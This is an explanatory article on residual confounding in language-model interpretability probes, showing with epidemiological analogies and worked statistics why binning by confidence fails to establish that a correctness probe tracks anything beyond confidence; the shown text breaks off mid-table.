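# Residual confounding in interpretability probes: testing whether a probe tracks one property beyond another

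## Probes, confidence and the problem of a shared cause

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a label from a language model's internal activations, the vectors that the model computes at each layer while it processes text. Probing is a method in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers have trained probes to predict grammatical categories, sentiment, whether a statement is true and, in much recent work, whether the model's answer is correct.

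Some researchers go further and make a beyond claim, meaning they claim that a probe carries information about one property (the target property) that a named rival property does not supply. For a correctness probe, the obvious rival is confidence, the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so a probe that picks up only confidence will still predict correctness fairly well. A common defence is to sort the answers into bins by confidence and show that the probe still predicts correctness within each bin. Epidemiologists have long used the same kind of sorting, and they call the confounding that can remain afterwards residual confounding.

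### How a probe works

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer outputs one vector per token. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a small 2.6-billion-parameter model whose vectors have 2,048 entries. Nobody can read such a vector by eye, so a probe reduces it to a single number.

Suppose the label is whether the answer is correct. The researcher puts a few thousand questions to the model, saves the activation vector $h$ at one layer and one token for each question, and marks every answer right (1) or wrong (0). The next step is to fit a logistic regression, the form that *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses for this purpose:

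$$p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$, without changing the language model, so that the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. For example, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) trains probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The training set has 2,000 arithmetic problems, of which the model solved 1,600.

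A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training items, so researchers score it on items it has not seen. If a model answers the same question four times, all four answers should be in the training set or all four in the test set. Otherwise, the probe can score well by recognising the question. Kirin reports that leakage between related items inflated results in earlier work on the same model.

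The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive item above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three correct answers get probe scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers get 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Correlation is the other yardstick. The correlation $r$ between two variables runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely they follow a straight line. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after removing from both the part that a third one predicts. For a probe score $P$, a label $L$ and confidence $C$, it is

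$$r_{PL\cdot C} = \frac{r_{PL} - r_{PC}\,r_{LC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PC}^2)(1-r_{LC}^2)}}$$

The numerator is the observed correlation minus the amount that would arise through $C$ alone. The denominator rescales this difference to account for the variation removed by controlling for $C$.

### What a high score establishes

A high AUROC on new items shows that the label can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model uses that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributed this gap to researchers fitting probes to a model that is already trained and frozen, without reference to the task the model was performing. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, advise using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter, then testing those hypotheses by intervening on the network.

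A more immediate problem for claims that a probe tracks one property beyond another is that its score may track something other than its label. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a probe that identifies a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Because many words occur almost exclusively in one category, the probe might get the category right by recognising individual words.

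*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that a score can reach a perfect AUROC for a target while also depending on a correlated nuisance. Let $T$ be the target and $N$ the nuisance, each equal to 0 or 1, and compare the scores $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, where $0 < \alpha < 1$. Under $s_2$, every item with $T = 1$ scores at least 1, and every item with $T = 0$ scores at most $\alpha$. Both scores therefore rank all positives above all negatives, which gives each a perfect AUROC.

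This happens with real probes too. Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, on data where the opinion of the food matched the opinion of the service 90% of the time. Among probes on one model with statistically equivalent AUROCs, flipping only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two service classes, depending on the probe, so AUROC did not reveal how strongly the opinion of the food affected each probe's score.

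### Measures of confidence

Researchers can't observe a model's confidence directly, so they use proxy measures. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 of them. Ten use token probabilities, thirteen use consistency across repeated answers, and four use the confidence the model states when asked. Most are variations on five ideas.

| Measure | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
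| Highest token probability | Take the largest probability that the model assigns to any next token | Canberra 0.7, Sydney 0.2, Melbourne 0.1: the measure is 0.7 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$ over the same probabilities; higher means less confident | The same three probabilities: 1.16 bits |
| Answer log-probability | Average the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4: −0.51, equivalent to a typical token probability of 0.6 |
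| Stated confidence | Ask the model for the probability that its answer is right | A reply of "85%": 0.85 |
| Agreement across samples | Put the same question several times and take the share of the most common answer | Seven of ten answers agree: 0.7 |

Each measure of confidence has variants. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) averages the log-probabilities so that a long answer doesn't get a low confidence score merely because it is long. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes an alternative to asking the model to state its confidence as a number, which is to ask it whether its answer is true and record the probability of the token "True".

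These measures capture different things. Entropy at the end of the prompt describes the choice of a single token, while the answer log-probability covers everything the model went on to write. Stated confidence can differ from both. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports Kumaran's finding that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct, whereas calibrated token log-probabilities did track correctness. Ruling out one measure therefore does not necessarily rule out confidence.

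Inconsistent terminology adds to the problem. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses "confidence probe" for a probe trained on correctness labels, which other researchers call a correctness probe.

### Coffee, cigarettes and confounding

Early studies linked coffee to pancreatic cancer. But smoking is a strong risk factor for that cancer, and smokers drink more coffee. *Coffee and pancreatic cancer risk among never‐smokers* (Zhou, Kuan and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the Million Women Study, a large British cohort, 26% of the women who drank five or more cups a day were smokers, against 11% of those who drank none. Smoking could produce the whole association even if coffee were harmless. Smoking is therefore a confounder, a variable that is related to both of the things under study and can produce an association between them.

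The natural remedy is to compare coffee-drinking smokers with other smokers. This helps, but "smoker" covers people who smoke three cigarettes a day and people who smoke forty. If the forty-a-day smokers also drink the most coffee, coffee will still be associated with cancer among smokers. The confounding that remains after an adjustment like this is called residual confounding. It can come from a confounder that nobody measured. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that it can also come from one that the researchers measured or modelled inadequately. According to Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, adjustment removes the bias from a confounder if the researcher has measured and modelled it correctly.

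Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by studying only women who had never smoked. They followed 309,797 of them for a median of 13.7 years. Women who drank five or more cups of coffee a day had 0.87 times the risk of those who drank none, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.18. Pooling these data with three smaller studies gave a relative risk of 1.00 for two or more cups. The design works because the confounder is zero for everyone who has never smoked, so coffee drinking can't be correlated with how much these women smoked.

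Few groups are that uniform. In *Coffee Consumption and Lung Cancer Risk*, Narita, Saito and colleagues (2018) found that men in a Japanese cohort who drank at least five cups of coffee a day had 1.88 times the lung cancer risk of men who drank none. Adjusting for smoking reduced this to 1.14. Yet among men with 20 or more pack-years of smoking (a pack a day for twenty years, or the equivalent), those who drank three or more cups still had 1.30 times the risk. The "20 or more" category has no upper limit, so smoking can still vary widely within it, and Narita and colleagues suggest that residual confounding might explain the result. Jabbari, Salari-Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and dose–response meta-analysis of prospective cohort studies*, pooled 14 cohorts and still found a relative risk of 1.28 for coffee and lung cancer. An association that persists within a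 broad group could reflect either residual confounding or a real effect.

### A probe that reads only confidence

A model's confidence can confound a probe's results, much as smoking confounded the apparent link between coffee and cancer. The parallel is not exact, because smoking causes cancer but a model's confidence need not cause its answer to be right. More plausibly, how well the model knows the subject affects both its confidence and whether its answer is right. This difference matters little for the statistics, because confidence only has to be related to the probe score and the label to be a confounder.

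The correctness probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) fails to detect answers that the model gives consistently and wrongly, and it does about as well as a majority vote at picking the best of several answers. A probe that had learned to track confidence would behave this way. Other explanations are possible, but the results suggest that the problem occurs in practice.

Question difficulty, like confidence, could be a shared cause. Kirin's probe, applied to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, predicted correctness on a logic task with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the log-probability of the tokens. But on 1,164 further questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question that might indicate its difficulty predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. Kirin then compared correct and wrong answers to the same question,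 so difficulty could not distinguish them, and the probe still scored the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs.

With real models nobody knows the true answer, so it helps to have an invented case in which the beyond claim is false by construction. Take the probe score $P$, the label $L$ for whether the answer is correct, and confidence $C$. Standardise all three, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let

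$$P = 0.8\,C + 0.6\,E_1, \qquad L = 0.8\,C + 0.6\,E_2$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are standardised random noise, unrelated to each other and to $C$. (A real answer is either right or wrong. Treating $L$ as a graded score keeps the arithmetic simple.) The probe and the label each correlate 0.8 with confidence and have no other link. They still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

This would pass for a good probe. If all the variables follow a bell curve and the top half of $L$ counts as correct, its AUROC is about 0.80, entirely because of confidence. The partial correlation controlling for $C$ is zero, since its numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0. But that calculation uses the true $C$, which nobody has for a real model.

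Sorting the items into confidence bins would not by itself reveal that this probe has no signal beyond confidence. With five bins, $P$ and $L$ will correlate positively in every bin, sampling noise aside, for the same reason as in the smoking example. A bin that runs from 80% to 100% confidence holds some items at 81% and others at 99%, and the items at 99% tend to have both higher probe scores and more correct answers. A researcher who expected binning to remove the effect of confidence would mistake this correlation for a signal beyond confidence.

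The amount of confounding that remains after binning by token probability depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall. Narrower bins reduce it, but they don't correct for measurement error, because the model's confidence can still differ between two items with the same token probability. Controlling for token probability in a regression has the same weakness. A claim that a probe tracks something beyond confidence therefore needs support from tests that don't depend entirely on a good measure of confidence. Such tests could use questions on which the model is confident and wrong, or change confidence inside the model and check whether the probe score changes with it.

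## State the claim and decide what must be held fixed

"The probe tracks correctness beyond confidence" can mean at least three things. The predictive reading is that the probe score improves predictions of correctness for someone who already has a given measure of the model's confidence. The semantic reading is that the score represents correctness and not confidence. The mechanistic reading is that the model uses information about correctness in a way that is not mediated by its confidence.

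Papers often don't make clear which of these the researchers mean. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, had a language model compare the wording of 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method could support. The figure falls to 47% if stock phrases such as "the circuit" count as harmless. In a typical case, a researcher trains a probe and then writes that the model "encodes" something. The word has no settled meaning even within that study, whose codebook lists "encodes" among the strongest claims but whose checklist for researchers puts it under association.

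### What evidence each reading needs

With $L$ for the label and $P$ for the probe score as before, let $M$ be a particular measure of confidence. The predictive claim is that

$$p(L \mid M, P) \neq p(L \mid M)$$

The researcher tests the claim by predicting correctness from $M$ alone, then from $M$ and $P$ together, and comparing how well each predicts on new questions. *Conditional probing* (2021) develops this idea into a measure of usable information beyond a baseline. Finding no improvement is weaker evidence than finding one, because information that one probe misses may still be present, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out.

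Binning is a rough version of this test. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.62 inside every confidence bin. This shows that the probe is predictive within each bin, but not which property it tracks. It could reach 0.62 by capturing the model's confidence more accurately than token probability does, or by capturing the difficulty of the question.

For the semantic claim, the researcher needs data in which confidence doesn't match correctness, such as confident wrong answers. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a feature that lines up with "honesty" on one set of texts. If the honest texts are also the formal ones, "formality" fits the feature equally well, and the researcher needs texts that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest, to tell which label is right.

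A representation of correctness is also conceptually hard to distinguish from confidence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes three criteria that Harding proposed for deciding whether a probe has found a model's representation of a linguistic property. One is that the activations could, in principle, misrepresent the property. For correctness, this means the state behind the probe score could be high for a wrong answer. But most people would call that state confidence if it is high whenever the model represents its answer as right, even when the answer is wrong. Anyone who makes the semantic claim should therefore say in advance where correctness and confidence would differ. For instance, they might predict that the probe score will be low for wrong answers even when the token probability is above 0.95.

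The mechanistic claim calls for an intervention. If $h_c$ is the part of the activations that lines up with the probe, and $y$ is some behaviour of the model, the researcher has to show that

$$p(y \mid do(h_c := \tilde{h}_c)) \neq p(y)$$

where "do" means that the researcher sets $h_c$ to a new value $\tilde{h}_c$ instead of merely observing it. A good probe score can't stand in for this step, because activations may contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which later layers never use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of mismatch in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the activations for the objects, yet replacing those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered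 little about the count.

A mechanistic claim about correctness beyond confidence is even harder to establish. The intervention would have to change some behaviour, such as whether the model revises its answer, through something other than the model's confidence. Comparing answers within bins involves no intervention, so it directly tests only the predictive claim.

### Where confidence sits among the causes

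Holding confidence fixed can remove a false association, remove a real one, or create a false one, depending on what causes what. Suppose we have 200 answers, half with high confidence and half with low, and we label each probe score high or low.

| | High score, right | High score, wrong | Low score, right | Low score, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Low confidence | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |

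Overall, 68% of answers with high probe scores are right, against 32% of those with low scores. This 36-point difference disappears when confidence is held fixed. Among high-confidence answers, 80% are right whether the probe score is high (64 of 80) or low (16 of 20). Among low-confidence answers, 20% are right whether the score is high or low.

**Confidence as a common cause.** Suppose confidence influences both the probe score and whether the answer is right, and nothing else links them. The 36 points are then spurious, and adjusting for confidence correctly reduces them to zero. Adjustment also works if knowledge of the subject drives both confidence and correctness, as long as only confidence affects the probe score. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* (Rohrer, 2018) explains that controlling for a variable anywhere along such a path blocks it. If knowledge also affects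 the score by a second path, some association will remain at every level of confidence. That association would help predict whether answers are right, but it would reflect how well the model knows the subject, not whether this particular answer is right.

**Confidence as an intermediate step.** Now suppose that a right answer raises the model's confidence, perhaps because the model checks its working and right answers usually pass, and that confidence raises the probe score. This can produce exactly the counts in the table, but here the probe does respond to correctness, through confidence. It gives high scores to 68 of the 100 right answers and 32 of the 100 wrong ones, and adjusting for confidence removes that entire difference.

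Epidemiologists call this mistake over-adjustment. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it is a mistake only relative to a stated question. The adjusted estimate of zero is wrong if the question is whether the probe responds to correctness at all, but right if the question is whether it responds by any route other than confidence.

Over-adjustment can enlarge an association as well as shrink it. Smit and colleagues simulated the effect of education on breast cancer in a population where education reduced smoking, smoking raised the risk of cancer, and education also raised the risk by other routes. The total effect was 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking removed the protective route and raised the estimate to 13 points. Adjusting for confidence could inflate a probe's apparent signal in the same way if correctness raised the probe's score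 directly but lowered it through confidence.

**Confidence as a common effect.** Suppose a probe detects only whether a question contains rare words, and gives those questions high scores. The researcher measures confidence by asking the model to state it after answering. Rare words lower the stated confidence and a right answer raises it, but rare words are unrelated to whether the answer is right. With 100 answers of each kind, the stated confidence is as follows.

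| | Rare words (high score) | Common words (low score) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Medium | High |
| Wrong answer | Low | Medium |

Across all 400 answers, the probe has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The high bin contains only right answers and the low bin only wrong ones, so the researcher can compute an AUROC only in the medium bin. There, every answer to a question with rare words is right and every other answer is wrong, so the probe has a perfect AUROC of 1.

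A collider is a variable that two others both affect. *Causal inference* gives a simple arithmetic example from Pearl and colleagues, in which $Z = X + Y$ and $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated. Knowing that $X$ is 3 doesn't help us infer $Y$ in general, but among cases where $Z$ is 10, it means that $Y$ must be 7.

The choice of data can have the same effect without any deliberate adjustment. In Rohrer's example, people complete a long, tiring questionnaire if they are clever or persistent enough. Among those who finish, cleverness and persistence may be negatively related even if they are unrelated in the population. A researcher who drops every question the model declined to answer could run into the same problem.

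The researcher can't tell from the counts alone which arrangement applies, since a common cause and an intermediate step can produce the same table. Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024), in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, conclude that no simple statistical rule can replace assumptions about what causes what. Timing does rule out some arrangements. Token probabilities at the end of the prompt exist before the answer does, so the answer's correctness can't have caused them, although the model's knowledge of the subject may have affected both. Stated confidence that comes after the answer could be an effect of its correctness. It is therefore risky to treat token probabilities and stated confidence as interchangeable controls.

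### Confidence as a measure and as a construct

Confidence is a construct, the thing a researcher wants to measure, while token probability and stated confidence are measures of it. Yu and colleagues give the similar example of socioeconomic status, for which researchers often substitute a person's highest educational degree. A researcher can directly test whether a probe tracks a property beyond the highest token probability. To claim that the probe tracks the property beyond confidence, the researcher must also argue that the measure captures confidence, or use a design that doesn't rely on the measure.

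Even confidence measures built from the same token probabilities can disagree. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, computed six of them, including the lowest top-token probability and the average log-probability. Suppose one answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, another has three tokens at 0.65, and every token is the model's top choice. The second answer is more confident by the lowest probability (0.65 against 0.4), but the first is more confident by the average log-probability (−0.38 against −0.43). Changing the measure could easily make the two answers swap confidence bins.

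Whether a probe tracks anything beyond a second property can depend on how that property is defined. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained a probe on whether a model's forecasts were correct and compared its outputs with the model's stated probabilities. The calibration error, roughly the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the forecasts proved correct, was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. The paper interprets the probe's output as a better-calibrated version of the model's own confidence. The probe therefore outperforms confidence if "confidence" means the stated probability, but if it means the model's internal confidence, the probe may simply be measuring it. Better calibration also does not prove that the probe adds information, since rescaling the stated probabilities might have closed the gap.

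*Not One Belief* reports a result from Miao and Ungar that could be misread in a similar way. They found that the direction of an accuracy probe was nearly perpendicular to the direction behind stated confidence. This is evidence that stated confidence doesn't explain the probe's results, but token probability still might.

The target property also needs a careful definition. Goel and colleagues inserted wrong intermediate results into multi-step arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them. On all five model variants, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.98. Yet the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the inserted error would lead to a wrong final answer. Such a probe tracks errors if "error" means a wrong intermediate result, but not if it means one that makes the final answer wrong.

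Correctness can be defined in more than one way. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two labels, one for whether a single answer is right and another for the share of right answers across 50 attempts. The second label is close to a measure of confidence, because if 45 of the 50 attempts give the same right answer, the label and the agreement across samples are both 0.9. It will therefore be hard to tell whether a probe trained on that label tracks correctness or agreement.

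### Writing the claim down in advance

Six measures of confidence and four choices for the number of bins give a researcher 24 possible analyses, and some may favour the probe by luck. Yu and colleagues describe a comparison of dissertations with the journal articles based on them. The articles used control variables differently and reported more statistically significant findings. Yu and colleagues recommend registering the analysis beforehand and disclosing any later changes.

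The template below includes several items from the checklist by Joshi and colleagues, such as the alternatives that remain open and the limits of the claim. It adds lines for the rival property and the causal assumptions. The entries are for a correctness probe like the one in the running example.

| Line | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Probe | Logistic regression on one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt |
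| Target property | Whether the model's single answer matches the reference answer |
| Rival construct | The model's confidence in its answer |
| Rival measure | Highest next-token probability at the end of the prompt |
| Reading | Predictive |
| Causal assumption | Knowledge of the subject affects both token probability and correctness |
| Hold fixed | Token probability, but not stated confidence, which comes after the answer and may depend on its correctness |
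| Result that counts against the claim | Adding the probe score to token probability does not improve predictions on new questions |
| Alternatives still open | The probe captures confidence better than token probability does, or it captures question difficulty |
| Scope | This model, on short factual questions |
| Permitted wording | "The probe score improves the prediction of correctness when token probability is already known" |

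To make the semantic claim about the same probe, the researcher would have to move both open alternatives to the list of results that count against the claim, and find questions that distinguish them from correctness. To make the mechanistic claim, the researcher would also have to add to the template an intervention and the behaviour it should change.

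## How much confounding is left inside confidence bins

If confidence is normally distributed, five equal-sized bins leave about a tenth of its variance inside the bins. In the running example, where the probe and the label are related only through confidence, that is enough to produce a within-bin correlation of 0.155 between them.

### The variance that bins leave behind

Standardise confidence $C$ and sort the items into $K$ bins with the same number of items in each. The total variance of 1 then splits into variation between the bins and variation within them:

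$$1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k^2 + v_K$$

$m_k$ is the mean confidence in bin $k$, and $v_K$ is the average variance of confidence within the bins. Comparing items only with others in the same bin removes the variance between the bin means and leaves $v_K$.

For a bell curve, the mean of each bin has a simple formula. If bin $k$ runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$, and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve, then

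$$m_k = K\,[\varphi(z_{k-1}) - \varphi(z_k)]$$

With two bins, the split is at zero, where the curve has a height of 0.399. The bin means are therefore ±0.798 and their squares are 0.637, so 36% of the variance remains within the bins. With five bins, the edges are at ±0.25 and ±0.84. The bin means are −1.40, −0.53, 0, 0.53 and 1.40, and their squares average 0.897, so 10% of the variance remains.

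The next step is to convert leftover variance into a spurious correlation. Suppose the effects of confidence are linear, so that $P = aC$ plus noise and $L = bC$ plus noise, with both standardised. Inside the bins, the covariance of $P$ and $L$ is $ab\,v_K$, and the variance of $P$ is $1 - a^2 + a^2 v_K$. If we subtract each bin's mean from its items and then correlate $P$ with $L$ across all the items, we get

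$$r_K = \frac{ab\,v_K}{\sqrt{(1-a^2+a^2v_K)(1-b^2+b^2v_K)}}$$

In the running example, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.8. The last column below is the correlation divided by its standard error. For 2,000 items and a true correlation of zero, that standard error is about $1/\sqrt{2000}$, or 0.022.

| Bins | Variance of confidence left inside | Spurious correlation | Standard errors from zero (2,000 items) |
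|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no binning) | 100% | 0.64 | 28.6 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.39 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.20 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.155 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.07 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.03 | 1.3 |

Five bins remove 90% of the variance in confidence, but the correlation between the probe score and the label falls by only 76%, from 0.64 to 0.155. Their covariance falls by 90%, from 0.64 to 0.066. But confidence also accounted for much of the variance in the probe score and the label, so each variance falls from 1 to 0.426. Dividing 0.066 by 0.426 gives the remaining correlation of 0.155.

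The two outer bins hold about 85% of the leftover variance because they cover the long tails of the bell curve, which makes them much wider than the middle bins. With five bins, the spurious correlations from the lowest bin to the highest are 0.28, 0.05, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.28. A researcher might conclude that the probe works best when the model is very sure or very unsure, even though the pattern comes entirely from the width of the bins.

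### Cochran's five strata

A well-known rule in epidemiology and statistics is that sorting a sample into five strata removes about 90% of the bias from a confounder. The rule goes back to William Cochran's 1968 paper on subclassification, the term for this kind of sorting. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, cite Cochran's observation that five subclasses remove at least 90% of the bias "for many continuous distributions". Rubin and Rosenbaum (2012), in *Reducing Bias in Observational Studies Using Subclassification on the Propensity Score*, mention an example from Cochran that compares the death rates of cigarette smokers, cigar and pipe smokers, and nonsmokers within age groups.

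The 90% is the same quantity as in the table, as the following argument shows. Suppose right answers have slightly higher confidence than wrong ones, by $\delta$ standard deviations on average. Within a bin, the ratio of right to wrong answers then rises with confidence at a rate of roughly $\delta$, so the difference in mean confidence is roughly $\delta$ times the variance of confidence in that bin. Averaged over the bins, the difference is $\delta v_K$, compared with $\delta$ before binning. If the probe score is linear in confidence, the bias shrinks in the same proportion. For a bell curve, five bins leave 10.3% of the bias, so the reduction falls just short of "at least 90%".

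This argument holds only if the bins are equal in size, confidence is roughly bell-shaped and measured without error, and the probe score changes linearly with confidence. The two groups must also be fairly close together in confidence, which they aren't in the running example if the top half of $L$ counts as correct. Right answers are then 1.28 standard deviations more confident than wrong ones, and five bins leave 13% of the difference.

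A larger problem is that removing 90% of the bias, as the rule promises, can be enough for estimating an effect but not for supporting a beyond claim. An epidemiologist estimating how much smoking raises the death rate may accept the remaining 10% of the bias from age because it will barely change a large effect. A researcher making a beyond claim usually tests whether the remaining association is zero. If the confounder created a strong association to begin with, the tenth that remains is enough to give the wrong answer.

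### Why more data makes the false finding firmer

With 100 items and five bins, the spurious correlation of 0.155 is about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so a typical study would report no significant signal beyond confidence. With 2,000 items, it is almost seven standard errors from zero, with a p-value below 10⁻¹¹ and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.20. With 20,000 items, the interval narrows to between 0.14 and 0.17, even though the true partial correlation is zero.

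More data reduces the random error but not the bias, which depends on the width of the bins. A significant result therefore makes chance an unlikely explanation, but differences in confidence within the bins could still explain it. Twenty bins appear to be enough with 2,000 items, but with 20,000 they give a spurious result about four standard errors from zero, so the number of bins has to grow with the sample.

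### When confidence piles up at the top

Real measures of confidence are rarely bell-shaped. Stated confidence in particular tends to saturate, with most answers given a value near the top of the scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, put 524 trivia questions to seven models and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the answers came with a confidence of 95 or more, and two of the models never gave a value below 50. If a researcher divided this scale into five equal bins, more than nine in ten answers would land in the top bin, which is close to not binning at all.

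Cacioli tested small models with a minimal prompt, so larger models or richer prompts may produce a wider spread. But size alone doesn't guarantee one. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked a 32-billion-parameter model to classify the sentiment of sentences and state its confidence. It used only eight different values on the whole dataset, and more than half of its confidence ratings were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also tended to reuse a few values.

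A hypothetical distribution shows how much the choice of bin edges can matter. Suppose the share of answers with confidence below $x$ is $x^{19}$. The average confidence is then 0.95, and 98.6% of answers have confidence above 0.8.

| Five bins | Share of answers in the top bin | Variance of confidence left inside |
|---|---|---|
| Equal width (0–0.2, 0.2–0.4 and so on) | 98.6% | 77% |
| Equal size (a fifth of the answers in each) | 20% | 18% |

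Equal-sized bins do far better here, although 18% is still well above the 10% for a bell curve. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* (Adelson, McCoach and colleagues, 2017) also found in simulations that equal-width strata removed less bias than equal-sized ones and left fewer usable strata.

Equal-sized bins are impossible when more than half the answers share one confidence value. Splitting those answers between two bins at random would not separate the more confident ones from the less confident ones. Merdjanovska and colleagues get a finer measure from the token probabilities for each digit. Suppose the model writes "95" after assigning probabilities of 0.8 to 9 and 0.2 to 8 for the first digit, and 0.9 to 5 and 0.1 to 0 for the second. The expected first digit is 8.8, which contributes 88, and the expected second digit is 4.5, so the confidence becomes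 92.5.

This method produced at least 630 distinct values on each of four datasets, enough for equal-sized bins. But the average AUROC for telling right from wrong classifications rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the extra detail added little information about correctness. A measure can have enough distinct values for narrow bins and still reflect the model's confidence poorly.

### Shuffling labels within bins

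Researchers sometimes back up a binned analysis with a permutation test. They shuffle the labels within each bin, recompute the within-bin correlation, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as large as the observed one. Shuffling this way seems to hold confidence fixed, because every label stays in its bin.

Shuffling labels inside a bin that runs from 80% to 100% confidence makes an answer at 81% as likely as one at 99% to receive any given label. This breaks the link between confidence and correctness inside the bin, along with any link between correctness and the probe score. The test therefore compares real data that contain leftover confounding with shuffled data that contain none. In the running example with five bins and 2,000 items, the shuffled correlations would cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 0.022,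 and practically none would reach 0.155.

In the running example, the test correctly rejects its null hypothesis that the probe score and the label are unrelated within each bin. But to show that the probe tracks correctness beyond confidence, the test would have to reject the hypothesis that they are unrelated among items with the same confidence, which is true in this example. A better null keeps each item's own chance of being right, for example by simulating its label from its confidence.

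Shuffling is valid if every item in a bin has exactly the same confidence. This is possible for some measures, such as the share of ten sampled answers that agree, which has at most ten possible values, so each can have its own bin. For a continuous measure such as token probability, validity depends on how smoothly the probe score and the label change with confidence.

Suppose that, per unit of confidence, the average probe score changes by at most $s_P$ and the average label by at most $s_L$. In a bin of width $w$, confidence can't have a variance above $w^2/4$, so if the two are unrelated at each exact level of confidence,

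$$|\mathrm{Cov}(P, L \mid \text{bin})| \le \frac{s_P\, s_L\, w^2}{4}$$

The leftover confounding is proportional to the square of the bin width, $w$, while random error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of items. The permutation test is therefore approximately valid when $\sqrt{n}\,w^2$ is small. With 16 times as many items, the random error is a quarter as large, so the bins must be half as wide to keep the same ratio of leftover confounding to random error.

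Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2022) proved more general results in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*. If hardly any two items share the same confidence, a test that is valid for every distribution has almost no power to detect a real signal. A useful test therefore has to make some assumption about smoothness. That assumption fails if, for example, the probe score and accuracy both jump at a confidence of 0.93. A bin from 0.9 to 1 would then mix two different groups, and narrowing the bins would help only by isolating the jump.

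### Checking the bins

A researcher can measure part of the leftover confounding directly by comparing the mean confidence of right and wrong answers inside each bin. This adapts a standard check from medicine. Rosenbaum and Rubin compared 1,515 heart patients who had received either surgery or drugs. They estimated each patient's propensity score, the probability of receiving surgery given the patient's characteristics, and sorted the patients into five equal groups by that score. Then they checked whether surgery and drug patients in the same group were alike on 74 characteristics. The median F statistic, which is large when two groups differ by more than chance would explain, fell from 10.9 before sorting to 0.2 after. But they warned that some bias could remain because patients in the same group did not have identical scores.

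For a probe, the average imbalance is

$$B = \sum_{k} w_k \left[\,\bar C_{k,\text{right}} - \bar C_{k,\text{wrong}}\,\right]$$

where $w_k$ is the share of items in bin $k$ and the two $\bar C$ terms are mean confidences. In the running example with the top half of $L$ counted as correct, the results for five bins are as follows.

| Bin | Right answers minus wrong answers, in standard deviations of confidence | Approximate AUROC of the probe |
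|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.33 | 0.6 |
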